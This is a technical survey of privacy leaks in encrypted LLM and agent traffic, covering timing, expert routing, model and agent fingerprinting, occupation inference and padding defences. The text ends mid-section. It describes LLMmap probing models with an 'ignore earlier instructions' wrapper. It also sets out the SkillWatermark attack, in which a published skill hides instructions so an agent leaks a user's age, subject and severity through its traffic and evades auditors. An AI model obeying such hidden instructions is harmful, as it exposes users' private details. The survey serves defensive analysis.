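Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before answering, and many chatbots show how long this takes. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this thinking time leaks information. The same arithmetic applies, so the length of the pause should give a rough count of the hidden tokens. That count would probably reveal more about how hard the question was than about its subject, and in an agent the pause would also include time spent waiting for tools.

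### When the text decides which parts of the model run

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in a layer and uses six per token. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu et al., 2025) reports that this cuts computation by 85%. Every token gets six experts, so the pace of the answer need not change much with its content. The content does affect which experts run and how many tokens each one handles, but an attacker normally has to share the machine to detect that.

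Ding and colleagues compared prompts about different illnesses and found that 353 of the model's 1,664 experts had clearly different workloads for the common cold and haemophilia, but only 85 did for liver cancer and colon cancer. By monitoring the hardware, they inferred patients' private details from healthcare prompts with 99.8% success and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses. However, the attacker needed unusual access, either through a program on the same processor core as the victim's or through permission to read the GPU's performance counters.

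In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) gave a decoder a complete record of the experts chosen, rather than collecting that record as an attacker would. The decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. This measures how much information about the text the choices contain, but a real attacker would have an incomplete and noisy record.

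The choice of experts can also reveal how an operator has configured an agent. Fu, Shao and colleagues (*PolicySniff*, 2026) timed their own work on a shared GPU to infer whether an agent's instructions favoured acting at once or asking for approval, with 94% balanced accuracy. They knew both possible settings and the exact task in advance, and their probing roughly tripled the agent's response time, which an operator might well notice.

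### Why a constant pace gives up the speed

The simplest defence is to make every token take the same time. To always have a token ready, the server has to run at the pace of the hardest text. In the Norvane example, that is one token every 50 milliseconds, because a round in which every draft fails produces only one token. The nine tokens would then take 450 milliseconds, compared with 360 for the large model without drafting. A provider that wanted a constant pace would do better to switch off speculative decoding, though it would lose a speed-up that Wei and colleagues put at two to five times.

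Carlini and Nasr propose sending messages at a fixed rate, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. At one message every 10 milliseconds, users would notice almost no delay, but traffic would grow by 50% to 300%. At one every 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic would fall below 10%, and each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later on average. This hides the timing of the tokens but not the length of the answer, because the stream still stops when the answer ends.

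To hide an answer's length, a service must pad its size and also delay it until the longest answer would have finished. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would add 93% to the average response time of one translation model, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the model's other languages. For the other two models, which split languages into tokens more evenly, the increase was about 13%. They also tried asking for 60-word explanations in the classification tasks. For an attacker with exact token counts, this reduced the success rate on GPT-4o from 88% to 62% but did not reduce it on Gemma 2.

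A provider can delay an answer without wasting computing power. Prefix caching is another speed-up that leaks information, and *Mirage* (2026) defends against this by holding back the reply while the GPU moves on to other requests. The provider still avoids the repeated computation, though the user no longer gets a faster answer.

Making the response time constant works only against someone who sees when the answer arrives. An attacker on the same machine can observe the computation, so that has to be constant too. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding dummy computation to blur the differences between experts, but they did not measure the overhead. In the extreme case, running all 64 experts for every token would cancel the 85% saving that was the reason for using a mixture of experts.

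## Can an eavesdropper tell which model an application uses and what kind of task it is doing?

The pace of an answer depends on the model as well as on the text. On the same hardware, a larger model usually takes longer to generate each token because it does more arithmetic, and models of similar size can run at different speeds because their designs differ. Knowing the model could help an eavesdropper choose among topic classifiers, which McDonald and Bar Or had to train separately for each service, but it would not by itself tell the trader anything about the takeover. The server's address often reveals the provider but not which of its models is answering. If the firm's application passes requests through its own server, the address may not even reveal the provider.

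### Recognising a model by its rhythm

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured the gaps between tokens for 16 small open models on a single graphics card. The average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 9.9 milliseconds for a Gemma model with 9 billion. The standard deviation for each model was usually below a millisecond, so the average alone separated many of them. On an ordinary processor, the same models took 20 to 140 milliseconds per token. A model's timing therefore depends on its hardware, and an eavesdropper would need new recordings if the provider changed its machines.

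The differences were much harder to see over the internet. With the server in Qatar and the client in Sweden, the average gap between packets rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, and the standard deviations were even larger. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute this to network conditions, but a likelier cause is that the tunnelling service between the two machines packed many tokens into each packet. At 15 to 20 tokens per packet, the average gap would lengthen by about as much as it did. A network delay that affects every packet equally leaves the gaps unchanged, and random delays mostly cancel out in the average.

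A neural network trained on the raw packet sizes and gaps memorised its training data and did badly on other recordings. The researchers then summarised each half-second of traffic with 36 statistics, such as how regular the gaps were and how packet size varied with timing. With these, the network recognised most of the 16 models with an F1 score above 0.85. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are:

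$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 for closely related models in Microsoft's Phi family. Since the 36 statistics include packet sizes, the experiment does not show how well timing alone would work.

In the commercial test, the researchers used ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through the companies' websites. They trained the classifier on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model. On traffic from another day, its average F1 score, weighted by how often each model appeared, was 85%. The score fell to 74% when the training data came from Qatar and the test data from Sweden, and to 71% when the researchers connected through a VPN, which hides the destination and adds another layer of encryption. An eavesdropper using such a classifier would often be wrong about the exact model but could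 usually still identify the company, because most of the mistakes confused models from the same company.

Alhazbi and colleagues instead wanted to let customers check that a reseller supplies the model it advertises. Customers can also investigate this by asking the model questions.

### Asking the model instead

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from each application's answers to eight questions. Asking for the model's name is unreliable. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and other models made similar mistakes, usually because their training data included text written by OpenAI's models. But a wrong answer still helps identify a model that gives it consistently.

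Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers similarly whatever instructions its operator has given it. They searched about 50 candidates for a small set that worked well together. "Who created you?" was useful, and so were harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently. Mixing several languages in one question also produced distinctive replies. Some questions worked better inside a command to ignore earlier instructions, which made the answers depend less on the operator's set-up. In one example, this raised accuracy by 4%. A small neural network then matched the answers to a model.

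An attacker who knows the version can tailor an attack to it. If the model is open, the attacker can download a copy and practise on it without alerting the application's operator. But the attacker needs access to the application. The trader has no account on the law firm's internal research tool, so only a passive method would work there.

LLMmap was also much less successful at the harder task of tracing modified models back to the models they came from. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 models. LLMmap's first choice was right for 5, and the right answer was among its top three for 11.

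### What bursts reveal about the model

The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues is the largest test of passive identification. They hosted ten open models of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters and summarised each recorded exchange with 168 statistics about its packets' sizes, directions and times. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. They divided the 60 prompts into five groups and always tested the classifier on a group it had not trained on, so it could not rely on memorising the traffic of particular prompts. It identified the correct model 95.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

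The abstract instead reports 97.7%, which *Detecting Shadow AI* repeats, but none of the experiments described in the body of the paper produced that figure. Nor did they produce the abstract's 76.7% for identifying types of prompt or 90.7% for identifying the tasks of agent teams. The body of the paper reports 67.4% and about 86% instead, and these results are safer to rely on because it explains how the researchers obtained them.

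Most of the information about the model came from bursts, which are unbroken runs of data packets in one direction. If a client sends 900 bytes and the server replies with packets of 200, 300 and 250 bytes, the exchange has two bursts, of 900 and 750 bytes. Burst statistics describe the size and duration of these bursts and the pauses between them, so they combine information about size, timing and order.

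| Statistics | Number | Accuracy using only these | Accuracy using all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Removing the burst statistics lowered the result by more than nine percentage points, while removing any other group made no difference or slightly improved it. The burst statistics had an advantage because there were so many of them, but the last column shows that they also contained information the other groups lacked.

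Two of the ten models were the 14-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-14B and a version of it further trained in scientific reasoning. The classifier recognised 100% of recordings from the base model and 96.7% from the other. The two share an architecture, so they should need about the same computing time for each token, but further training changes how a model words and formats its answers and when it stops. Those differences were visible in the traffic because the server sent each piece of text in its own message. This pair was probably easy to separate, because a base model is trained only to continue text, not to answer questions. Two chat models with similar training might be harder to tell apart.

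### Measuring the leak in bits

Accuracy depends on the choice of classifier, so Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated how much information the traffic contains about the model. They measured it in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If ten models are equally likely, the eavesdropper starts with an uncertainty of

$$H(M) = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32 \text{ bits}$$

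The leakage, or mutual information, is the amount by which seeing the traffic reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(X;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid X)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $X$ is the observed traffic, and $H(M \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the model after observing the traffic. A leak of one bit would be like narrowing ten models down to five, and a leak of 3.32 bits would identify the model every time.

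The sizes of bursts in the replies leaked an estimated 3.02 bits, which leaves 0.30. Fano's inequality converts that remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate, $P_e$:

$$H(M \mid X) \le h_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2 9$$

where

$$h_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The term $h_2(P_e)$ is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the right model is one of the other nine, which adds at most $\log_2 9$ bits. With an error rate of 3%, the right-hand side is about 0.19 + 0.10 = 0.29, which is slightly too small. The error rate must therefore be above 3%, so an eavesdropper using these burst sizes could be right at most about 97% of the time. A random forest using the same burst sizes was right 86.9% of the time.

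The 97% is a ceiling, and possibly no classifier can reach it. It also depends on the estimate of 3.02 bits, which may count some information more than once. The researchers removed the burst statistics that overlapped most, then combined the rest as if they were independent for any given model. By the same method, the gaps between packets leaked 1.68 bits and gave an accuracy of 59.4%. The total size of a reply gave only 23.1%, because it varies so much with the prompt.

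Much of the information in burst sizes may have little to do with how the models write. For each model, the smallest burst in a reply was exactly the same size in at least half of the recordings, and this most common size took eight different values across the ten models. If it had never varied for a given model, it alone would have identified the model 80% of the time and carried about 2.9 bits of information. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the smallest burst may reflect records that the server adds to the stream, such as metadata or an end marker. The length of a record containing the model's name, for example, would depend on the name. An operator could remove such a clue by changing the record's format, and an eavesdropper might not find it on another server.

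Packet-size statistics identified the model 87.8% of the time when they covered both requests and replies, but only 23.4% of the time when they covered replies alone. The two tests used different sets of statistics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the information came from the requests, which is another reason for caution.

### More candidates, reworded prompts and other temperatures

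Identification accuracy fell only slightly as candidate models were added, from 98.5% with five to 92.2% with twenty. With a simpler set of 35 statistics, accuracy was much lower, falling from 76.0% to 48.8%.

Changing the prompts had a larger effect. In a separate test, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.2% on ordinary traffic to 69.5% when the researchers surrounded each prompt with extra instructions in the style of LLMmap. Accuracy showed no steady trend when they changed the models' temperature setting. It was 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5.

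These results show that a fingerprint is fragile, but rewording prompts or changing the temperature probably protects an application less than the results suggest. The researchers trained the classifier on traffic from one fixed set-up. An eavesdropper who expected these changes could record examples and retrain the classifier. The researchers did not report testing this, and they did not test traffic shaping, in which a provider changes the size and timing of the packets.

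The benchmark used small models on the researchers' own server, so the lower scores that Alhazbi and colleagues obtained on commercial websites are a better guide to what an eavesdropper could expect, though companies have since replaced the models tested on those sites. The public *MIRAGE-GenAI-2025 Dataset* could support more realistic tests. It contains traffic from people using the ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini mobile apps, some with prompts they chose themselves, and labels each recording with the app and the activity.

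### What kind of request is it?

The benchmark has ten prompts of each of six types: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanation and adversarial requests. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, so differences between models could not help it tell the prompt types apart. In each test, they trained the classifier on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12.

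Request length was an obvious clue to the task. A typical summarising request took 1,388 bytes because it included the text to be summarised, while a typical mathematics question took about 78. Using only the requests, the classifiers were right 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. But a user can make a prompt longer or shorter without changing the task, so the researchers concentrated on the replies. Using only the replies, the classifiers were right 67.4% of the time. Using both requests and replies gave a slightly lower accuracy of 65.1%, perhaps because the classifiers relied on patterns in prompt length that did not hold for new prompts.

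The result of 67.4% is an average over ten models with a standard deviation of 11 points, so results varied widely between models. Timing was the most useful group of statistics on its own, at 55.4%, followed by packet size at 49.1%. The total size of the reply added almost nothing to the other statistics. The classifiers recognised 80% of summarising requests but only 53% of coding requests, and they mistook 16% of the coding requests for mathematics. Answers to both coding and mathematics requests often proceed in steps, and their packets arrived at similar intervals.

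Ten prompts are a small sample of what people ask a model to do under a heading such as "writing code", and many of the prompts were textbook exercises, such as implementing binary search. The categories also describe the form of a request, not its subject. The trader might learn that an associate was having documents summarised, but that would reveal little because lawyers do it in nearly every case.

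### What is a team of agents working on?

A team of agents produces more traffic than a single question does, and the pattern of that traffic depends on how the agents divide the work. Pouryousef and colleagues set up teams of two to five agents and gave them 15 tasks of each of ten types, including contract analysis, research, bargaining, clinical reasoning and fixing software bugs. Every agent used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so differences between models could not reveal the task. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and the model but not the messages the agents sent each other.

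The experiments used two arrangements of agents, a "graph" in which every agent could communicate with every other and a "star" in which a central planner coordinated the work. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 10%.

| What the observer used | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All 247 statistics, all agents | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Workflow statistics only, with no sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
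| Traffic of one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic of up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The workflow statistics include the timing of calls, the idle periods between them and how activity changed over a run, so padding every packet to the same size would not completely hide the task. The single-agent results matter when the agents run in different places, because an eavesdropper on one network might see only part of the team.

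Sizes made a large difference, and the most informative statistic in both arrangements was the size of the larger bursts that agents sent to the model. This raises the same problem as prompt length did with single questions. The task types came from several existing collections, including one of medical exam questions, one of legal problems and one of real software faults. Tasks from the same collection tend to have a similar format and length, so the classifier may partly have recognised the collection. Testing it on tasks it had not trained on does not solve this problem, because new tasks from the same collection would look similar too. The 54% to 59% from workflow alone is therefore a more cautious estimate of what the agents' way of working reveals.

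The data are also in some doubt because the paper gives two different run counts without explaining the difference. Its methods section reports 4,070 successful runs, 3,970 of them with usable recordings, but its abstract reports 2,838 runs. The researchers recorded the agents' traffic inside the machine, before it crossed any outside network, so the recordings lack the delays and regrouping of packets that an internet provider would see. In experiments by Alhazbi and colleagues, moving to another network lowered the score for identifying models by 11 points compared with the test on another day.

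The classifiers also depended on how the agents were organised. Accuracy was 83% when the researchers trained and tested on the same arrangement, but fell to 52% when they trained on a graph and tested on a star, or the reverse. A law firm that built its own team of agents would probably be a harder target than one that bought a popular product, because the trader could buy the same product and train a classifier on its traffic. The trader might first use a tool such as AgentPrint to confirm that the firm uses that product. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), AgentPrint identified agents from their traffic with an F1 score of 0.866.

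## What does traffic between a user and an agent reveal about the agent and the user?

AgentPrint uses the traffic between a user's browser and an agent that runs on its provider's servers, so the eavesdropper does not see the agent's own visits to websites and tools. An agent on the user's computer would expose those visits too. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* that research agents contact 70 to 140 domains per request.

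### What tools do to the traffic

Unlike a chatbot's reply, which is a single stream of text, an agent's reply has gaps while its tools run, and the length of each gap depends on the tool. The steps tend to follow an order that suits the task, and images or files arrive as bursts far larger than any text. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, the paper that introduced AgentPrint, illustrates this with six recordings.

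| Task | What the traffic looked like |
|---|---|
| Searching a journal's website | Bursts during the search, then more during the summary |
| Drawing a diagram | Text describing the layout, one call to a slow outside service, a long silence, then several requests from the browser |
| Searching the literature | One quick call to an outside service, a long summary straight afterwards, then several requests from the browser |
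| Writing Python code and running it remotely | A long exchange with many steps |
| Generating an image | Text describing the picture, a wait, then a large burst |
| Plain conversation | A fairly even flow |

The diagram and literature agents both relied on an outside service, but only the diagram agent's traffic had a long silence, because its service was slow and the literature agent's was fast.

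### How AgentPrint learns an agent's fingerprint

The researchers tested AgentPrint on GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can customise with instructions, files and tools. All GPTs share ChatGPT's domain, and encryption hides the part of the web address that identifies each one. The researchers chose 50 of the most popular GPTs, which received about two-thirds of visits to the top 500.

An agent for writing emails will answer a health question much as any chatbot would, so a recording of that answer reveals little about the agent. The researchers therefore needed prompts that triggered each agent's main function. They first asked each agent to describe its functions, imagine situations in which someone would need them, and write the requests that person would make. An agent named Diagram listed six kinds of chart it could draw, which its public description did not make clear. The researchers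 then corrected the prompts using each agent's public description and their own trial conversations. For example, one agent needed a PDF to work on, and a tattoo-design agent called for a theme, style, placement, size and colour.

This gave 150 prompts per agent. A program typed them into a browser, uploaded any files, and followed a link in the reply about half the time. The researchers discarded poor recordings and kept 7,311 from the 50 agents. Each recording used a different prompt.

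AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal time slices, so a slice of a 90-second recording lasts 50 milliseconds. For each slice $j$ and direction $d$, it calculates

$$N_d(j) = \text{number of packets} \qquad B_d(j) = \text{total bytes}$$

Counting packets and bytes in each direction over 1,800 slices gives 7,200 numbers per recording. Packet counts mostly reflect the rhythm of the work, while byte totals also reflect the kind of material the agent sends. A convolutional neural network then classifies the recording. It slides small filters along the data, so it can learn to detect a pattern, such as a silence followed by a large burst, wherever it occurs.

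### Recognising the behaviour and the agent

The classifier first had to distinguish five behaviours: calling an outside service, analysing a document, generating an image, sending the user to a link, and replying in plain text. The paper's main text reports an F1 score of 0.924, but its appendix gives 0.889 for what appears to be the same test. In many of its mistakes, the classifier took replies with links for plain text or calls to outside services. Five behaviours is a coarse division compared with the 47 groups of actions in *ANT* (2026), a dataset for auditing agents through their traffic.

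Identifying the agent was harder, since a random guess among 50 would be right only 2% of the time. The researchers tested two kinds of eavesdropper, one who saw only the traffic with ChatGPT and one who saw everything the browser sent and received. They repeated the test with some recordings from agents the eavesdropper was not looking for. The table gives the average F1 score over all agents.

| Traffic observed | Only the 50 agents | Other agents included |
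|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| Everything in the browser | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The median agent scored above 0.80 even with other agents included. The extra traffic helped because some agents give users links to distinctive websites, so part of the improvement depends on the user clicking the link.

These are strong results for live commercial traffic, but the choice of agents made the task easier. The researchers excluded GPTs that used no special tools, such as a language teacher that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and discarded short text-only replies. The classifier did worst on agents that mainly produced plain text, so it would probably have done poorly on the excluded material too. The test with other agents was also undemanding, since it used 428 recordings (about 6% of the total) from 166 unfamiliar agents, when more than 755,000 GPTs existed in October 2024.

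All the recordings in the AgentPrint experiments came from a scripted browser. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* reports that website classifiers trained only on scripted browsing were less than 10% accurate on traffic from people. The drop might be smaller for agents, because the agent produces most of the traffic once the user has sent a prompt, but the AgentPrint experiments didn't test this with real users.

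Recognising a specialised agent often reveals the subject of the conversation. Traffic from a general-purpose agent reveals much less, since the agent uses the same tools for many subjects. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) retrained AgentPrint's classifier to guess the subject category of requests to four general-purpose and research agents, including OpenAI's Codex. The classifier was right 43% of the time on single questions from the Stack Exchange websites and 16% of the time on personalised conversations. Liang and colleagues caution that adapting an attack to a new setting may change how well it works. Still, a law firm whose associates use one general agent for everything would be a harder target for the trader than a firm with a separate agent for mergers.

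### From a person's agents to their occupation

An eavesdropper who identifies the agents someone uses over several weeks can build a profile of that person. AgentPrint used a language model to judge what the use of each of 12,432 popular GPTs would reveal by itself. The model judged that about 80% would give some indication of the user's occupation, but fewer than 4% would indicate anything about health. An eavesdropper interested in health could still watch for those few hundred GPTs.

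To infer occupations, the researchers used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 923 occupations down into detailed work activities. A language model decided which activities each agent could help with. The overlap between an agent's activities $D_a$ and an occupation's activities $D_o$ is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\,|D_a \cap D_o|}{|D_a| + |D_o|}$$

If an agent helps with 10 activities, an occupation involves 30, and they share 8, the similarity is 2 × 8 / (10 + 30), or 0.4. Occupations with similar activities form 12 groups, such as managers, medical workers and legal services, and the method estimates how well each agent fits each group. It then divides that fit by the group's average across all agents, because an observer can't infer a user's job from an agent that suits everyone. The logarithm of this ratio is the agent's score for the group, $R$, which is positive if the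 agent fits the group better than average and negative if it fits worse.

The last step combines the user's agents, giving more weight to those used most:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_i \alpha(1-\alpha)^{i-1} R_{i,c}$$

Here $c$ is the group, $i$ is the agent's position in the user's ranking, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weights fall. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the associate in the takeover case uses a contract reviewer most and a slide maker second. Suppose also that the contract reviewer scores 1.2 for legal services and 0.1 for managers, while the slide maker scores −0.2 for legal services and 0.6 for managers. Legal services then gets 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.55 and managers get 0.20, so an observer using this method would guess that the associate works in law.

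The researchers tested the method on simulated users, each with a ranked list of five agents. One language model generated a working day for each occupation, and another picked the agents that would help. For 3,306 users in occupations where language models can assist with many activities, the method's top three guesses included the user's group 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for three random guesses among the 12 groups. Accuracy fell to 58.9% over all 923 occupations, largely because the method did very badly on machine operators and machinists.

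The simulated results partly measure agreement between language models, because the researchers used models both to choose the users' agents and to determine which work those agents suited. For a more realistic test, they recruited 49 people who had used language models before, showed each person 55 agents, and asked which ones they would probably use at work. The top-three accuracy in this test was 69.1%.

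That figure is weaker confirmation than it looks, because 33 of the 49 participants were managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers. Someone who always named those three groups, without observing anything, would have been right 67.3% of the time. The table makes the same comparison for one, two and three guesses, using the reported group sizes.

| Guesses allowed | Simulated users: AgentPrint | Simulated users: always naming the largest groups | Real people: AgentPrint | Real people: always naming the largest groups |
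|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41.2% | 21.2% | 46.3% | 26.5% |
| Two | 63.4% | 39.2% | 60.1% | 51.0% |
| Three | 73.9% | 51.7% | 69.1% | 67.3% |

The single guess is better evidence than the top-three figure that people's choice of agents reveals something about their work. It was right 20 percentage points more often than always guessing "manager", and that gap is probably too large to be chance even with 49 people. The comparison also assumes that an eavesdropper knows the largest groups in advance, which they wouldn't. The top-three figure, which the paper's abstract highlights, adds almost no evidence for real people.

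Participants chose agents from a list, and the researchers did not observe what they actually did. The list may have prompted participants to choose agents that matched their job titles, and the researchers added random errors to imitate mistakes in identifying agents. The experiment therefore tests whether stated preferences match occupations, not whether anyone could recover those preferences from weeks of traffic. The method also did poorly on simulated users in legal services, because few of the agents suited legal work. For these users, the first guess was never right, and the top three guesses included the right group only 29% of the time.

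### A skill that turns the question into a signal

People can ask the same thing in many ways, which limits any attack that relies on recorded examples. *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) recorded an agent answering questions about planets and black holes. The traffic for the two subjects differed clearly when the wording was fixed, but overlapped completely when the style varied. The paper's attack avoids this problem by making the agent produce a recognisable pattern whenever the user mentions a particular subject.

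An attacker can make an agent's traffic reveal more about its user by publishing a skill, which is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. The attacker must also be able to watch the victim's connection. Among the skill's ordinary instructions, the attacker hides some that depend on the user's request. In one example, an older person asks which foods lower blood sugar. The skill tells the agent to answer briefly if the user seems elderly, then to fetch reference images if the question is medical, and finally to write more or less depending on severity. Each instruction seems helpful, but together they let the attacker infer the user's age group, the subject and the severity from the sizes of three bursts of traffic.

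The general scheme gives each keyword a binary code. In each round, the agent follows one pattern for a 1, such as a short answer and a pause, and another for a 0, such as a detailed answer with a web search. The skill can create several rounds from one request by placing tool calls between parts of the answer. Li and colleagues calculate that four rounds can distinguish $2^4 = 16$ keywords, but the practical limit is 15, because a request with no keyword also produces 0000. A request with two keywords can also be misread. If "takeover" is 1010 and "lawsuit" is 0110, a question about both produces 1110, which might be the code for "patent".

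Li and colleagues preferred vague phrases such as "as few as possible" to exact character limits, which would look suspicious to a reviewer. The vague phrases also controlled the length of replies quite well. Telling the agent to wait did not work, because it generated extra text while "waiting" and changed the size of the burst. A command that paused the computer gave precise delays, and a web search gave delays that were less precise but looked more natural.

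Li and colleagues tested a three-round pattern with Anthropic's Claude Code, using skills from 14 fields and a proxy to imitate a VPN. The first round was unreliable because some requests, such as those in an academic style, conflicted with the instruction to be brief. Using the second and third rounds, they detected 98.8% of the recordings that contained the pattern and wrongly flagged 8% of those that did not. *SkillWatermark* describes the 98.8% as decoding success, but that figure measures only whether the pattern was present. Li and colleagues leave recovering the user's request to future work.

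A false-alarm rate of 8% is also high for an eavesdropper who doesn't know who has installed the skill. If one session in 100 used it, 10,000 sessions would produce about 99 correct detections and 792 false alarms, so about 11% of the alarms would be correct.

Liang and colleagues measured how often they could recover the hidden value, using a version of the attack that placed the instructions in web pages instead of a skill. With a list of 12 coded terms, they decoded the value correctly 69% of the time on single questions and 67% in conversations. These figures count only trials in which the pattern appeared, so the success rate over all attempts would be lower.

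### Why audits of skills missed it

Such a skill would not be hard to publish. ClawHub, the largest public registry of skills, required only a text file of instructions and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). By February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills there to twelve accounts. The trader would have more difficulty persuading the law firm to install the skill and also finding a way to watch the firm's connection.

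Auditors mostly look for skills that steal data, run dangerous code or exceed their permissions, and SkillWatermark doesn't need to do any of these. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) describes the registry's three scanners. One checks files for known malware, another searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, and the third assesses a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. None fully observes what an agent does when it runs the skill. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found executable code in only 44.3% of ClawHub's skills, which further limits what scanning code can detect.

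Li and colleagues modified more than 100 skills and report that auditing tools based on language models approved all of them. The tools treated different answers for older and younger users as ordinary personalisation, which many legitimate skills also provide. But Li and colleagues do not name the tools or give detailed results, so it is hard to know how strict the reviews were.

As a defence, they propose that audits also check whether a skill produces patterned traffic across several rounds. They did not build or test such a check, and it would probably flag many honest skills, because skills that shape traffic in some way account for about 68% of installs on ClawHub in their survey. A narrower test might work better. An auditor could run a skill on pairs of requests that differ only in a sensitive detail, such as the user's age or the name of an illness, and look for consistent differences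 in the traffic. Some honest skills would still fail, but they would be leaking the same information by accident.

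## How well can providers hide the size and timing of their traffic?

A provider can change the size of its messages, the times at which it sends them, or both. Methods that add little delay or traffic obscure one signal and leave the others largely intact. Hiding nearly everything requires either slower answers or much more traffic.

### One short answer under three defences

The four tokens of the earlier example, "The target is undervalued", travel in records of 80, 84, 80 and 89 bytes. Suppose the model produces them at 0, 20, 40 and 110 milliseconds, with the last one delayed because it is hard to predict. The table shows what an eavesdropper would record if the service padded each message with up to 31 random bytes, sent the tokens in pairs, or sent one 110-byte record every 30 milliseconds.

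| Defence | Record sizes (bytes) | Times sent (ms) | Total bytes | Average delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 84, 80, 89 | 0, 20, 40, 110 | 333 | None |
| Random padding | 94, 87, 107, 98 | 0, 20, 40, 110 | 386 | None |
| Grouping in pairs | 87, 92 | 20, 110 | 179 | 22.5 ms |
| Constant rate | 110, 110, 110, 110, 110 | 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 | 550 | 10 ms |

Random padding hides the length of each token, so the 94-byte record could hold any token of up to 17 bytes. But an eavesdropper can still count the tokens and see the pause before the last one. The total amount of padding is also fairly predictable over a long answer. For 400 tokens it would be about 6,200 bytes, usually give or take 200, so an eavesdropper could subtract that and estimate the length of the text to within 10% or so.

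Grouping tokens in pairs hides each token's length and the time between the two tokens in a pair. It also saves bytes because both tokens share one set of formatting. An observer can still see each pair's total length and that the second pair arrived late. Grouping also adds delay, because the provider holds "is" for 70 milliseconds until "undervalued" is ready.

If the service sends records at a constant rate, the eavesdropper sees five identical records and cannot tell that the fourth is empty. Only the length of the answer still shows, and to hide it the service would have to keep sending records after the answer ended. If it made every answer last 30 seconds, this four-word answer would take 1,000 records and 110,000 bytes.

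### What the Whisper Leak experiments found

McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, grouping and injection as defences. With injection, the service mixes fake messages of realistic size into the stream at random times, which blurs both size and timing without delaying the real tokens. In their version, fake messages outnumbered real ones by about two to one, and total traffic doubled or tripled.

| Defence | Service | How they tested it | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
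|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | New recordings of live traffic | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | Simulation on earlier recordings | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injection | GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | Simulation on earlier recordings | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These are small reductions, but McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for the comparison because it was highly vulnerable and the defences had little effect on it. The defences helped some other models more. When the classifier used only packet sizes, injection lowered its score from 90.0% to 72.1% on xAI's Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% on DeepSeek-R1. Injection did not help Gemini 1.5 Flash, which already sent its text in very large groups.

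In the simulations, grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models. GPT-4o mini was an exception, and McDonald and Bar Or do not know why. The simulations may overstate how well grouping works, though, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus leaked a lot even though it actually sent its tokens in groups. One possible reason for the difference is that the simulation put exactly five packets in every group, whereas a real service's group sizes can vary with the text.

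The padding result is the only one from a deployed defence. McDonald and Bar Or attribute the remaining leak to timing and cumulative sizes, which fits the fact that random padding tends to average out as sizes are added up. The 92.9% score with padding is hard to interpret, because the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on this service without padding in their main experiment. The new recordings may have contained a different mix of questions, which would change the AUPRC. The drop of about five points is therefore more informative than the 92.9% score.

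### Why a fall of five points could matter

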